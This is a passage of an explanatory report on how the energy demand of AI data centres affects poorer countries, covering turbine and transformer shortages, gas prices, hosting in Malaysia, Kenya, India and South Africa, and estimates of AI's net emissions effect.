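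The delays still have consequences. In May 2026, the Philippines issued red alerts, its most serious warning of a power shortage, for two of its grids. Malaysia is keeping nearly 5 GW of old gas plants open for longer, while Indonesia can fall back on coal. Thailand has more capacity than it needs, so the delays have little effect there. Nearly everyone in these countries already has electricity, so the main risk is that it becomes less reliable or more expensive.

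African buyers order turbines from the same manufacturers and wait in the same queue. Utilities that already need government bailouts would find it especially hard to pay millions of dollars years before a turbine arrives.

Countries can also meet growing electricity demand without much gas. Gas fell from 12.6% of India's electricity in 2010 to 2.3% in 2025 even as demand grew, according to Ember's *Gas growth slows as clean power dominates new demand growth*. But India relied heavily on coal, so avoiding gas does not by itself make a power system clean. IEEFA expects the delays in Vietnam and the Philippines to give solar power and batteries more time to replace planned gas plants.

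### Transformers and cables

Energize's *Global grid expansion faces delays as supply chain pressures mount* describes an IEA survey in which manufacturers and buyers reported waits of up to four years for large transformers, twice as long as in 2021. Transformer prices had risen about 75% since 2019 after adjusting for inflation, and cable prices had nearly doubled. Data centres are one cause, along with electric vehicles, air conditioning, new factories and the replacement of ageing grids.

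The clearest evidence of direct competition comes from the United States, where The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that utilities and data-centre developers are competing for the same factory slots. In India, Megaproject reports that the solar company Waaree Energies bought control of a transformer maker after shortages delayed renewable projects. This shows that the shortage has reached a poorer country, but not that data centres took the equipment Indian developers needed.

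American demand for transformers could well make electricity harder to get in poorer countries. The United States imports more transformers than any other country, and about three-quarters of the medium-sized and large ones come from Mexico, China, South Korea and Europe. Factories there also supply other buyers.

The transformer shortage may have stopped getting worse. The consultancy Rystad Energy finds that waits and prices have largely levelled off over the past year, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. Manufacturers expect to add more than twice as much capacity in 2026 as in 2025. One Chinese company has delivered medium-sized transformers to the United States in six months and very large ones in a year, while some Western factories quote three to six years. But in September, Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026)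 still put waits at more than 160 weeks.

Poorer countries can buy transformers from suppliers in China, India and Turkey that have spare capacity, if their lenders' rules allow it. Village connections mostly need small transformers, while the longest waits are for the large ones that serve power stations and national grids. Competition from data centres is therefore more likely to delay a new transmission line than a household connection.

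### Does American gas use make imported gas dearer?

Countries without enough gas of their own can import liquefied natural gas (LNG), which exporters cool into a liquid and ship. The United States is a major exporter, and many of its contracts tie the LNG price to the American gas price. If data centres burn more gas and push that price up, importers with these contracts pay more.

In *The Consumption of Energy by Data Centres* (2025), Lydia Powell and Akhilesh Sati of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argue that data centres will probably raise the price of traded gas and coal in the longer term, as their share of energy use grows. This would make energy less affordable in the Global South. Powell and Sati accept that the effects may be mainly local at first. They base their argument on how markets work and do not measure a price rise.

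Spencer and Singh expect gas generation for data centres to more than double to about 340 TWh a year by 2030, with especially strong growth in the United States. By a rough calculation, the extra 170 TWh or so would require about 35–40 billion cubic metres of gas a year. In 2025, companies approved more than 100 billion cubic metres a year of new LNG export capacity, nearly 90% of it in the United States. Export terminals will therefore probably add more to American gas demand than data centres will, but they will also give importers more LNG to buy.

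Suppose, purely for illustration, that data centres raised the American price of natural gas by $1 per million British thermal units (MMBtu). Many export contracts charge 115% of the American price plus a fixed fee, so an importer would pay $1.15 more per MMBtu. In a power station that turns half the fuel's energy into electricity, this would add about 0.8 cents per kWh, an increase that would matter to a poor country.

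Bangladesh and Pakistan have some protection from American gas prices because they buy much of their LNG from Qatar under long-term contracts tied to the price of oil. They are more exposed when they buy single cargoes on the open market, where lower US exports can raise the price for all buyers.

The same reliance on Qatar left both countries badly exposed to the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026. The conflict effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's LNG, more than 100 billion cubic metres a year. That is more than twice the extra gas that data centres are likely to burn in 2030, and buyers had no time to prepare for the disruption. The conflict also damaged two of the 14 production units at Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, and the IEA warns that repairs could take several years. AI is not to blame for the high gas prices of 2026,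 but data centres could slow their fall once supplies recover.

### Are data centres drawing money away?

In 2025, investors spent more than $100 billion, about 3% of the world's energy investment, on power plants, grid upgrades and electrical equipment for data centres. Africa's entire energy sector received less than that. AI companies also issued around $200 billion in debt that year. In principle, borrowing on this scale can raise interest rates for everyone, which hurts poorer countries most because their projects already pay high rates.

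Low investment predates the AI boom, however. Emerging economies outside China received only 10% of the growth in energy investment over the past decade, according to Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers 260 billion in 2025*. The recent rise in borrowing costs also has a clearer cause. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) attributes it to the Middle East conflict, which stoked fears of inflation. Gulf investors, who increasingly fund infrastructure abroad, may also need more of their money for repairs at home.

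Share prices suggest investors don't expect AI to transform the energy business as a whole. Between December 2022 and January 2026, the value of American utilities outside the main data-centre regions rose 17%, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose more than 70%. The IEA concludes that AI's demand is too small to lift the whole energy sector. Makers of turbines and electrical equipment are exceptions, as are some nuclear companies and energy start-ups.

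This fits a shortage of factory capacity better than a general shortage of money. The evidence is indirect, though, because an American utility's share price can't show whether a bank chose a gas plant in Texas over a solar farm in Kenya.

### Do technology companies make clean power cheaper?

Data-centre companies signed contracts for more than 40 TWh a year of renewable electricity in 2025, about 40% of all such corporate purchases. *The Global AI Buildout Needs Energy Transition Guardrails*, from the American environmental group NRDC, puts these companies' share of clean power contracts at about half. Such contracts help developers finance new plants. They can also bring manufacturers large orders that lower their costs, which benefits buyers everywhere.

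For solar power, both the harm and the benefit look fairly small. Supplying all 40 TWh from new solar farms running at 20% of capacity would take about 23 GW of panels. The world spends $365 billion a year on solar projects, enough for about 520 GW at the average cost of $0.7 billion per gigawatt. The technology companies' contracts would take only about 4% of that, leaving most panels for other buyers, though developers can still choose to work in richer markets.

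They also did little to make solar panels cheaper. A gigawatt of solar capacity cost about $3 billion in 2015, and the IEA attributes the fall in cost since then to cheaper panels, larger factories and government support.

Technology companies could make more difference to less mature technologies. Meta has agreed to buy up to 150 MW from a new kind of geothermal plant, which could eventually help countries that lack the natural hot water and steam ordinary geothermal plants use. Developers have announced 45 GW of small nuclear reactors for data centres, but the first are not due until around 2030. Data centres may have 20–25 GW of large batteries by then, up from 5 GW in 2025. These purchases could lower the technologies' costs if the projects succeed, but poorer countries will have to wait to benefit.

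### What this means for people without power

New electricity connections in Africa have sped up despite the equipment shortage. Mission 300 is now connecting people at nearly double its initial pace, according to SEforALL's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026). The programme might have moved even faster with cheaper equipment.

A small home solar system needs no gas turbine, imported fuel or large transformer. Fifteen African countries imported record amounts of solar equipment in the first quarter of 2026, worth more than $400 million in total, compared with $650 million in all of 2025. The Middle East conflict probably encouraged some of these purchases, because solar panels can replace expensive diesel.

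AI's effect on the equipment market matters more as countries move beyond basic access. A household can run lamps and a phone charger from a rooftop solar panel, but factories and hospitals usually need a reliable grid. A country trying to reach 1,000 kWh per person will have to buy large transformers, and perhaps gas turbines, in the same markets as the companies building data centres.

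## What happens when poorer countries host the data centres?

Malaysia has about 1.4 GW of data-centre demand and has so far met it without serious shortages, though it plans to build much more gas power, partly to meet that demand. In Kenya, a proposed 1 GW site stalled after the president learned that it would need nearly half the electricity the country uses. A host country is more likely to benefit if it has spare power and makes the data centre pay for the power plants and power lines it needs.

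### How one customer can change everyone's bill

Supporters of hosting argue that a large, steady customer makes electricity cheaper for everyone. Owning power stations and lines costs nearly the same regardless of how much electricity people buy, so another big customer spreads those costs over more units. Banks may also be more willing to finance a new plant if it has a long contract with a rich company. Critics expect data centres to take scarce electricity, push up tariffs and keep old coal and gas plants running.

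Either can happen on the same grid. Suppose a small country's power system has fixed costs of $500 million a year and sells 10 TWh a year. A data centre then arrives that uses another 2 TWh a year.

| Situation | Fixed costs a year | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $500 million | 10 TWh | 5.0 cents |
| It uses spare capacity | $500 million | 12 TWh | 4.2 cents |
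| It needs new plants and lines | $650 million | 12 TWh | 5.4 cents |
| It closes after the country has built them | $650 million | 10 TWh | 6.5 cents |

At the original 5 cents, the data centre contributes $100 million a year to fixed costs. Other customers gain if it adds less than that to the system's costs and lose if it adds more. A special tariff could charge it the full $150 million for the new equipment. If the data centre might leave early, the country also needs a long contract or a deposit.

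A new power plant doesn't necessarily supply people nearby either. The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) favours hosting data centres on the right terms, but warns that their power deals generally give other consumers no right to any of the output.

### Four host countries

The Malaysian column covers the country's whole data-centre industry, and the others each cover one project.

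| | Malaysia | India (Google, Visakhapatnam) | Kenya (Microsoft and G42) | South Africa (Cape Town) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1.37 GW in use, 12.3 GW approved | about 1 GW planned | 100 MW planned, rising to 1 GW | not in the planning application |
| Power source | mainly a gas and coal grid | a mainly coal grid, unless Google adds clean power | geothermal | a mainly coal grid |
| Terms | higher connection charge, 30% renewable minimum | tax concessions | developers wanted state guarantees | not public |
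| Share of demand | about 7% of the peninsula's electricity | about 0.4% of national peak | about 4% of national peak, rising to 42% | unknown |
| Progress | operating and growing | announced in 2025 | stalled | approved in July 2026, then appealed |

### Malaysia: far more approved than running

Malaysia's data centre boom began when Singapore stopped approving new centres from 2019 to 2022 and $35 billion of investment went to the neighbouring state of Johor, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

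Malaysia's data centres drew 1,374 MW in August 2026, out of 2,346 MW contracted (The Star, *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah*, 2026). The government had by then approved 12.3 GW of supply for data centres and expected their maximum demand to reach 8.39 GW by 2030 (The Star, *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told*, 2026). Actual demand was about 11% of the approved supply.

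The gap between contracted and actual power use creates a financial risk, because the utility must be ready to supply power that customers may never buy. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* reports a warning that some operators' short commitments could make it harder to recover the cost of new power plants and lines. American limits on AI chips add to the risk. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) singles out projects that depend on Chinese demand as vulnerable.

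Forecasts of data centres' share of demand vary widely:

| Year | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7% on average, 9.3% in one hot week | Malaysia's power consumption, Energy Commission |
| 2027 | 11% | Malaysia's power demand, energy ministry |
| 2031 | 18% | new Johor sites' share of the peninsula's supply, research firm BMI |
| 2035 | up to 31% | the peninsula's power demand, Energy Commission |
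| 2050 | 21% | Malaysia's power demand, energy ministry |

The Energy Commission's figures come from AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026), and the ministry's come from The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). The second headline overstates the role of data centres. The ministry expects total demand to grow from 22.5 GW in 2027 to 49.8 GW in 2050. Its percentages imply that data centre demand will grow from about 2.5 to 10.5 GW over the same period, which is 29% of the total increase.

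BMI forecasts that new data centres in Johor will need about 30 TWh a year by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). Their extra demand would equal more than 90% of the growth in Peninsular Malaysia's generation, leaving little for new factories or air conditioners. BMI thinks local substations and transmission lines could run short before power stations do, because major grid projects take five to ten years.

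Most of the new supply will probably come from gas. Malaysia wants 9 GW more gas capacity by 2032, partly to replace coal plants, which it plans to phase out by 2044. BMI expects annual gas generation to rise by 13.6 TWh, which would emit about 6.7 million tonnes of CO2 at 490 g per kWh. Data centres add to the need for gas, but it is harder to tell whether they are delaying the coal phase-out, since the government might have chosen the same date without them.

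Zulkifli (2026) reports in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* that the country will have enough power for the next two years. But no new gas plants will open in 2026 or 2027, and the heat that raised data centres' share to 9.3% in August also left hydroelectric reservoirs very low. Adequate supply may therefore depend partly on the weather.

### Kenya: 1 GW on a 2.4 GW grid

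In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, the centre of Kenya's geothermal industry. It was to start at 100 MW and grow to 1,000 MW, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Kenya's electricity demand peaks at about 2,400 MW.

President William Ruto later said that switching on the site would mean having to "shut off power for half the country", as quoted in Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center*. He was exaggerating only slightly, since the full site would have drawn power equal to about 42% of national peak demand, though the first stage would have drawn just 4%. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the announced $1 billion would pay for only about 33 MW of AI data centre, far less than the site Ruto described.

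His comparison also assumes that the data centre would use existing power. If the developers had paid for 1 GW of new geothermal plants, Kenyans could have kept all the electricity they had. But Kenya builds geothermal plants slowly. Kamau reports in *Menengai geothermal plants deliver 70MW to Kenya's grid* that two new plants at Menengai recently began supplying 70 MW after nearly a decade of delays. A 1 GW data centre would need about 14 times as much.

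Money was at least as big an obstacle. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft wanted guaranteed annual capacity payments and the government did not agree to them. Sandy Okoth of Kenya's investment agency said at GITEX Kenya, a technology conference, that G42's request for state guarantees for the full expansion would have made taxpayers liable for a private investment. Under these terms the public would have backed the data centre financially, whereas supporters of hosting expect the data centre's payments to help fund the power system.

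The developers of Microsoft's $1 billion data centre in Kenya had not broken ground by September 2025. Global Finance calls the project abandoned, while *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, September 2026) describes it as stalled. Kenya had little power to spare. President Ruto said the country was cutting supply to some areas every day between 5 pm and 10 pm (Citizen Digital, *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*).

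A Greek company, Amaco, has proposed a separate $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would stay off the national grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). It would run on liquefied natural gas. This would avoid taking power from other Kenyans, but it would add emissions and contribute nothing to the grid's fixed costs. The project still needs approval.

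### India and South Africa

In October 2025, Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian port of Visakhapatnam, with about 1 GW of capacity planned. India's peak demand reached 250 GW in 2024, so the site would add about 0.4% to that peak. A site of the same size in Kenya would add about 40% to the country's peak demand.

National figures can hide local strain, however. India's data centres cluster in a few cities, especially Mumbai, where regulators have let Tata Power's coal plant at Trombay keep selling power beyond its earlier contracts. Data centres are at most part of the cause, since demand in Mumbai is growing for many reasons. The Visakhapatnam site's emissions will depend on how much clean power Google adds. If the site ran at 70% of capacity on average Indian grid power, which emits roughly 700 g of CO2 per kWh, it would emit about 4.3 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

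South Africa gets most of its electricity from coal, and power cuts were frequent until 2024. Data centres will probably remain a small part of national demand. The IEA projects that they will use more than 25 kWh per person in 2030, or about 1.6 TWh a year, which is under 1% of the electricity the country uses now.

The dispute in Cape Town is about disclosure. In July 2026 a city planning tribunal voted four to one to rezone land for two very large data centres, although the application did not say how much water or electricity they would use. Residents appealed, and the city confirmed that it was drafting new rules for large data centres, according to Gakii's Greenpeace Africa article, *Africa is not your server*. Nobody can judge whether the grid has room for a project without knowing how much electricity it will use.

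### Could a data centre switch off at peak times?

A grid has to be big enough for its busiest hours, so a customer that stops using power in those hours costs much less to supply. In Kenya, a data centre that shut down from 5 pm to 10 pm could still run for 79% of the day without adding to the evening shortage.

Leaving a data centre idle is expensive because AI chips cost far more than the power they use. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a 100 MW site costs about $3 billion. If the owner spreads that over five years, every idle hour wastes about $68,000, and five idle hours a day would waste $125 million a year. A battery could power the site for those five evening hours instead, but it would have to store 500 MWh. Operators could also reduce demand by pausing training while continuing to answer users' requests.

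Kenya already uses cheaper off-peak tariffs to encourage customers to shift their demand, and Business Daily's *Electricity bill savings hit Sh8bn as more firms shift to off-peak operations* indicates that many firms have responded. An AI company has less reason to shift than a cement works, because electricity is a smaller part of its costs. A host government that wants flexible demand will therefore probably have to require it as a condition of grid connection.

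### New rules in host countries

Malaysia has adopted the most detailed rules of the four countries. The main measures from 2025 and 2026 are:

| Place | Measure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | connection charge raised from 8.50 to 89.64 ringgit per kW | who pays for the grid |
| Malaysia | at least 30% renewable energy for new projects | emissions |
| Malaysia | operators must show they have their own power and water before connecting | short supply |
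| Malaysia | separate wholesale power market for large users, planned for 2029 or 2030 | other customers' supply |
| Johor | ban on the two most water-intensive types of data centre | water |
| Selangor | 30% local content | few benefits for local firms |
| Kenya | off-peak tariffs, and private power contracts that can use state-owned lines | evening shortages and lack of new plants |
| Kenya | operating licence costing 15 million shillings, about $116,000 | oversight |
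| India | tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies using Indian data centres | attracting investment |

*New data centre projects subject to higher load connection charge* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports the new connection charge and renewable minimum. *Malaysia bakal rangka pasaran elektrik khas pusat data menjelang 2029* (Zulkifli, 2026) gives the dates for the separate market. *Kenya's New KES 15 Million Data Center License* (Sakwa, 2026) describes Kenya's licence.

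Malaysia's charge has risen more than tenfold, but its effect depends on how often companies pay it. A 100 MW site would owe about $2.2 million, which is less than 0.1% of the cost of an AI data centre if paid only once. If companies paid once for all 8.39 GW of demand expected in 2030, the charge would raise about 750 million ringgit, less than 2% of the 43 billion ringgit that the national utility plans to spend on the grid. If they paid every month, it would raise about 9 billion ringgit a year and could cover all the planned grid spending in five years. Data centres also contribute through their ordinary electricity bills, and other customers will use some of the new lines.

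The 30% renewable minimum allows a site to get up to 70% of its electricity from gas or coal. It helps the climate only if companies meet it with new clean power rather than the output of existing solar farms.

Strict rules can also send investors elsewhere. Interest is already growing in Thailand, according to an analyst at the property firm Savills quoted by Reuters. The Tony Blair Institute fears a race to the bottom, in which governments compete by offering lower taxes, guarantees and looser environmental rules. It recommends that poorer countries agree on common terms, including investment in new renewable power or grid upgrades, public reporting of energy and water use, and local training.

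That would be difficult to arrange, since each country could gain by undercutting the others. But Johor has kept attracting projects since it tightened its vetting in 2024, and its planned capacity is eight times its current capacity. A country with good land, power and connections can evidently set demanding conditions for developers.

### Jobs, revenue and control

Hosting brings construction work, tax and rent, but few permanent jobs. The Tony Blair Institute notes that data centres run with minimal staff, and most of the economic value comes from AI services, which usually earn money where people use them. The institute warns that hosting could become an "extractive sector", in which a country supplies power and water while the profits go abroad. Ng Sze Han, who oversees investment in Selangor, told Reuters that data centres had historically "delivered limited spillover to the local economy".

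Governments usually publicise total investment, which is a poor measure of local benefit. Malaysia has approved 117 data centres worth 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion), according to The Star's *Govt to ensure power demands of data centres do not affect other* (2026). Much of that money will pay for imported chips and equipment, and some projects may never open.

Direct revenue can be small too. Data centres in Johor, Selangor and Negeri Sembilan use 28.68 million litres of water a day, and Malaysia charges data centres a special rate of at least 5.30 ringgit per cubic metre. If they pay that minimum on all of it, water sales would bring in about 55 million ringgit ($14 million) a year. Taxes on profits and property could bring in much more, but generous tax breaks would reduce that.

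The case for hosting is stronger when the data centre serves local users. A hospital or bank can keep sensitive records under its own country's laws, and a government can reserve some of the computing capacity for universities and start-ups. Snehar Shah, who runs the Kenyan operator iXAfrica, argues that Africa should use its renewable resources to become more self-reliant, and that shared data centres are cheaper and more efficient than companies' own server rooms.

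Data centres much smaller than a gigawatt can bring these benefits. A 2025 industry estimate cited by allAfrica put the combined load of East Africa's data centres at about 30 MW. Doubling that would add a little over 1% to Kenya's peak demand, even if every new site were in Kenya. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer at the software firm Innowise, recommends small modular sites beside geothermal or solar plants. Size matters even more in Rwanda, where a 100 MW site would need about a quarter of the country's 406 MW of generating capacity.

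### Water and local opposition

Residents of southern Johor protested against a data centre complex in February 2026, in what AsiaOne calls the first protests of their kind in Malaysia. Johor had already banned sites that could need up to 50 million litres of water a day, more than all the data centres in the three Malaysian states use now. One operator there uses only treated wastewater. A Malaysian minister said in October that states sometimes approve projects without considering whether they have enough water (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

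Malaysia's central bank says a 50 MW data centre can use as much water as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000. The true number of Malaysian households for electricity is probably several times higher, because a site running at 70% of that capacity would use about 14,000 kWh a year for each of the 22,000, which is more than an average American home uses.

Greenpeace Africa does not oppose all data centres. Sherie Gakii asks who benefits, who bears the burden on water and electricity supplies, and who decides. Those are reasonable tests, and the Cape Town application failed the second test because residents could not see the figures. Her argument is weaker against a small site that brings its own clean power and publishes its water and electricity use, since that site could meet all three.

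### What a country loses by having none

Only 32 countries had AI-focused data centres at the end of 2025, so very few of the poorest countries can have had one. Rwanda has three data centres of any kind, and Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have four each. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* reports that Africa has 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity and that only 5% of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need.

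Local computing is expensive where it exists. In May 2026, renting one H100 chip in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour, while the world average was $7.32. A university that needed eight chips for 1,000 hours would pay about $108,000 instead of $59,000.

Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks these prices, blames limited supply and high energy costs, but limited supply must matter far more. An H100, with its share of servers, networks and cooling, draws about 1.7 kW, so even at 30 cents per kWh it would use only 51 cents of electricity an hour, compared with a price gap of $6.23. Cheaper power alone would therefore do little to make African computing affordable.

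Many users can avoid the higher price by renting chips abroad over the internet. This works for a student training a small model, but not for a hospital that must keep its records in the country. It also leaves users dependent on foreign companies and governments. For countries with very weak grids, such as Chad and Sudan, the Tony Blair Institute recommends sharing computing with neighbours or getting access through international organisations while they build up their power and internet networks. That seems sensible in Chad, where only 13% of people have electricity.

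## Can AI save more emissions than it causes?

The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times what it expects all data centres to emit that year. This would require very wide adoption, and nothing now under way will bring that about. The estimate leaves out the extra energy people may use because AI makes things cheaper. Most of the evidence for savings comes from small specialised models rather than the large general ones that cause most of the growth in electricity demand.

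### Where the big estimates come from

The IEA takes real examples of AI saving energy and scales the savings up to whole sectors. For its Widespread Adoption Case, the IEA (2025) assumes that companies overcome most barriers to using AI, such as missing data and incompatible equipment. It lowers its estimate for regions with poor digital infrastructure and leaves out future inventions.

Spencer and Singh estimate the energy saving at 13.5 exajoules (EJ) in 2035, about 8 EJ of it from industry. An exajoule is 278 TWh, so the total is about 3,750 TWh. That is more than Indonesia's energy use today and 3% of the world's final energy use. Final energy is energy as it reaches users, such as petrol at the pump or electricity at the meter.

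Some evidence supports the savings in individual cases. IEA's *AI and climate change* gives typical savings of about 10% from heating and cooling control in buildings with management systems, 5–10% from better driving and route choice, and just over 2% from improving the fuel mix in cement kilns. But the number of buildings, drivers and factories that will adopt these tools by 2035 is an assumption.

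*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates much larger savings of 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035, from only three sectors.

| Sector | Assumed effect of AI by 2035 | Saving, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more electricity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | substitutes' market share rises from 8–14% to 18–50% | 0.9–3.0 |
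| Cars | more shared journeys, and electric cars' adoption rate 25–28 percentage points higher | 0.5–0.6 |

Stern and colleagues rated each low-carbon product on price, appeal and ease of access, with and without AI, then converted the ratings into market shares using the past growth curves of similar technologies. The ratings for 2035 are judgements, and the team relied on expert opinion to decide which of the three qualities mattered most in each sector. The underlying data are not public.

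At the top of the range, more than half the saving comes from meat and dairy substitutes, on the assumption that AI finds proteins that taste better than meat and dairy and cost no more. The power estimate is also optimistic. Better forecasts help mainly by reducing the electricity that grids waste. They could raise output by 20% this way only if grids would otherwise waste at least a sixth of what solar and wind plants could generate.

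The IEA's estimate is closer to the evidence because it is at least based on things AI already does. Both estimates were made more carefully than one Google used for years, that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) traced that figure to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated from its "experience with clients".

### What the real cases measured

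Published cases of AI savings are often hard to assess because they lack a comparison or measure something other than energy. In Chile, an AI model forecasts wind power up to 15% more accurately than the previous industry standard. Spencer and Singh report that grid operators waste less wind power as a result, but they don't say how much less, so nobody can convert the improvement into tonnes of CO2.

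In eight European countries, AI controls 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings, which lets grid operators cut demand by up to 2 GW, or about 8 kW per building, when supply is short. These cuts help keep the grid stable and may avoid running the dirtiest power stations, but much of the heating or cooling may happen at another hour instead.

Spencer and Singh estimate that existing AI tools can cut energy costs by 3–10% in heavy industries such as steel and aluminium. Their Brazilian example is a tool that predicts conditions inside a blast furnace so that operators can use less fuel per tonne of iron. They give no figure for that plant.

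A small specialised model can save far more emissions than it causes, even if most of the savings credited to it would have happened anyway. Google said its solar-mapping tool would help its partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. Joshi points out that this figure counts everything the rooftop panels avoided, including panels that people would have installed without the tool. But even if the tool were responsible for only 1% of the installations, it would have saved 60,000 tonnes and emitted about 1,000.

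### The AI that saves energy and the AI that uses it

Joshi, an energy analyst writing for campaign groups, collected 154 claims about AI's climate benefits from eight prominent sources, including IEA chapters and company reports. He found that 97% concerned "traditional" AI, such as forecasting and image recognition, and only four concerned general chatbots and similar tools. Just 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing.

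The 97% is a share of claims, not of tonnes saved. Joshi also counts language models built for a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional AI. Counting them as generative AI would make the split less stark. But Spencer and Singh draw a similar distinction, finding that specialised models in science and energy typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models, which are the main cause of data centres' growing demand. Joshi cites scenarios from Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, in which generative AI uses 6–14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

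David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, objects to arguments that use one kind of AI to defend the other: "We can have the former without the latter." The journalist Karen Hao compares such arguments to justifying a rocket by citing the benefits of a bicycle because both are transport.

### Can frontier models speed up clean technology?

Defenders of frontier AI reply that its largest climate benefit may come from research. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 depend on technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. If AI brought forward better batteries or fusion power by several years, it could save far more emissions than it would by tuning heating systems. The IEA's figure of 1.4 billion tonnes excludes such breakthroughs.

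The best evidence so far concerns materials. At one American laboratory, AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard physics calculation, reducing years of work to days. One candidate might cut a battery's lithium content by about 70%. Google DeepMind's GNoME model identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had previously found.

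These results show that AI speeds up the search for materials, which is only the first stage. Someone still has to make each material, test it for thousands of charging cycles and build a factory, so a discovery in 2026 may do little for emissions before 2035. For fusion, Spencer and Singh say researchers use AI, but they don't estimate how much time it saves. Investment has also been small, with AI-focused companies receiving only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups, according to IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia, an online energy magazine.

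The battery and crystal examples also used specialised models, though frontier research helped improve such models. The transformer, the design behind large language models, has improved predictions of how materials behave, and scientists increasingly use language models to work through papers and data, so the two kinds of AI are not completely separate. These links are a weaker justification for all the electricity frontier models use, because materials scientists can reuse a published design however many people use chatbots. The justification will get stronger as frontier models do more of the research themselves.

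### Rebound effects

Greater efficiency makes an activity cheaper, so people may do more of it. This rebound effect can cancel part or all of the saving. If AI cuts a car's fuel use per kilometre by 10% and people drive 11% further, they use about as much fuel as before. Self-driving cars could have a larger effect by drawing passengers away from buses and trains.

Neither the IEA nor Stern and colleagues subtract rebound from their estimates. The IEA says rebound could cancel all the savings but considers it too uncertain to set an upper limit. Stern and colleagues add that rebound can be helpful, for example if cheaper energy makes it easier to run equipment that captures carbon.

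### AI in the oil and gas industry

Oil companies use AI to interpret underground surveys, choose where to drill and run wells remotely. The IEA estimates that widespread use could cut the cost of a new deepwater oil project by up to 10%. Such a project costs about $25 a barrel to develop and operate, so the saving would be up to about $2.50. Cheaper production could lower the oil price slightly and lead people to burn more.

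The head of Kuwait's state oil company told S&P Global that AI analysis had supported major offshore discoveries. He expects the first well to give access to reserves equal to three years of the country's production. At a typical 2.5 million barrels a day, that is about 2.7 billion barrels, and burning them would emit roughly 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2. But attributing all of those emissions to AI would repeat the mistake in Google's solar claim, since the Kuwaiti company might have found the oil without AI, and some of the oil will replace supply from elsewhere.

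AI can also make oil production cleaner. Abu Dhabi's ADNOC used AI to control the gas it injects into wells to lift the oil, and cut the amount it injects by about 30%, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The IEA calculates that continuous leak detection at sites that operators now check quarterly or less often could prevent nearly 2 million tonnes of methane emissions a year, equivalent to about 60 million tonnes of CO2. This saving is worthwhile, but it equals only about a sixth of what data centres may emit in 2035, and a modest increase in oil use could cancel it.

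### Faster economic growth

If AI makes workers more productive, people will earn more and spend some of the money on things that use energy. OECD modelling suggests that AI could make the world economy 1.3–3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. Spencer and Singh calculate that this would raise energy demand by 0.9–2.6%, or 6–19 EJ. The IEA's summary of the same work gives 1–4%, but that looks like the rounded range for economic growth, so 0.9–2.6% is probably the better guide.

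Energy demand would grow less than income because much of the economic growth would come from services in rich countries, where people already have most of the energy they want. Some people would also spend their extra income on electric cars or more efficient appliances. Unlike wasted electricity, the extra energy would make people better off, which matters most in countries where people use very little energy.

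### What would make the balance favourable?

Consider first only the savings and the data centres. The IEA's full potential is 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, and its central projection for data centres is about 350 million. For the savings to be larger:

share of the potential achieved × (1 − rebound) > 350 ÷ 1,400, or 25%

If the world achieved half the potential savings and rebound cancelled half of those, the remaining savings would equal the 350 million tonnes emitted. AI-focused sites would probably cause about half of those emissions, so counting only those sites lowers the break-even point to about 12% of the potential savings, after rebound.

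Economic growth makes the test much harder to pass. Energy use emitted 37.8 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2024, so an increase of 0.9–2.6% would add about 340–980 million tonnes if energy were no cleaner than today. The table adds this to the data centres' emissions but leaves out rebound and cheaper oil.

| Million tonnes of CO2 in 2035 | Small growth effect | Large growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, full potential | −1,400 | −1,400 |
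| All data centres | +350 | +350 |
| Extra economic growth | +340 | +980 |
| Balance | −710 | −70 |
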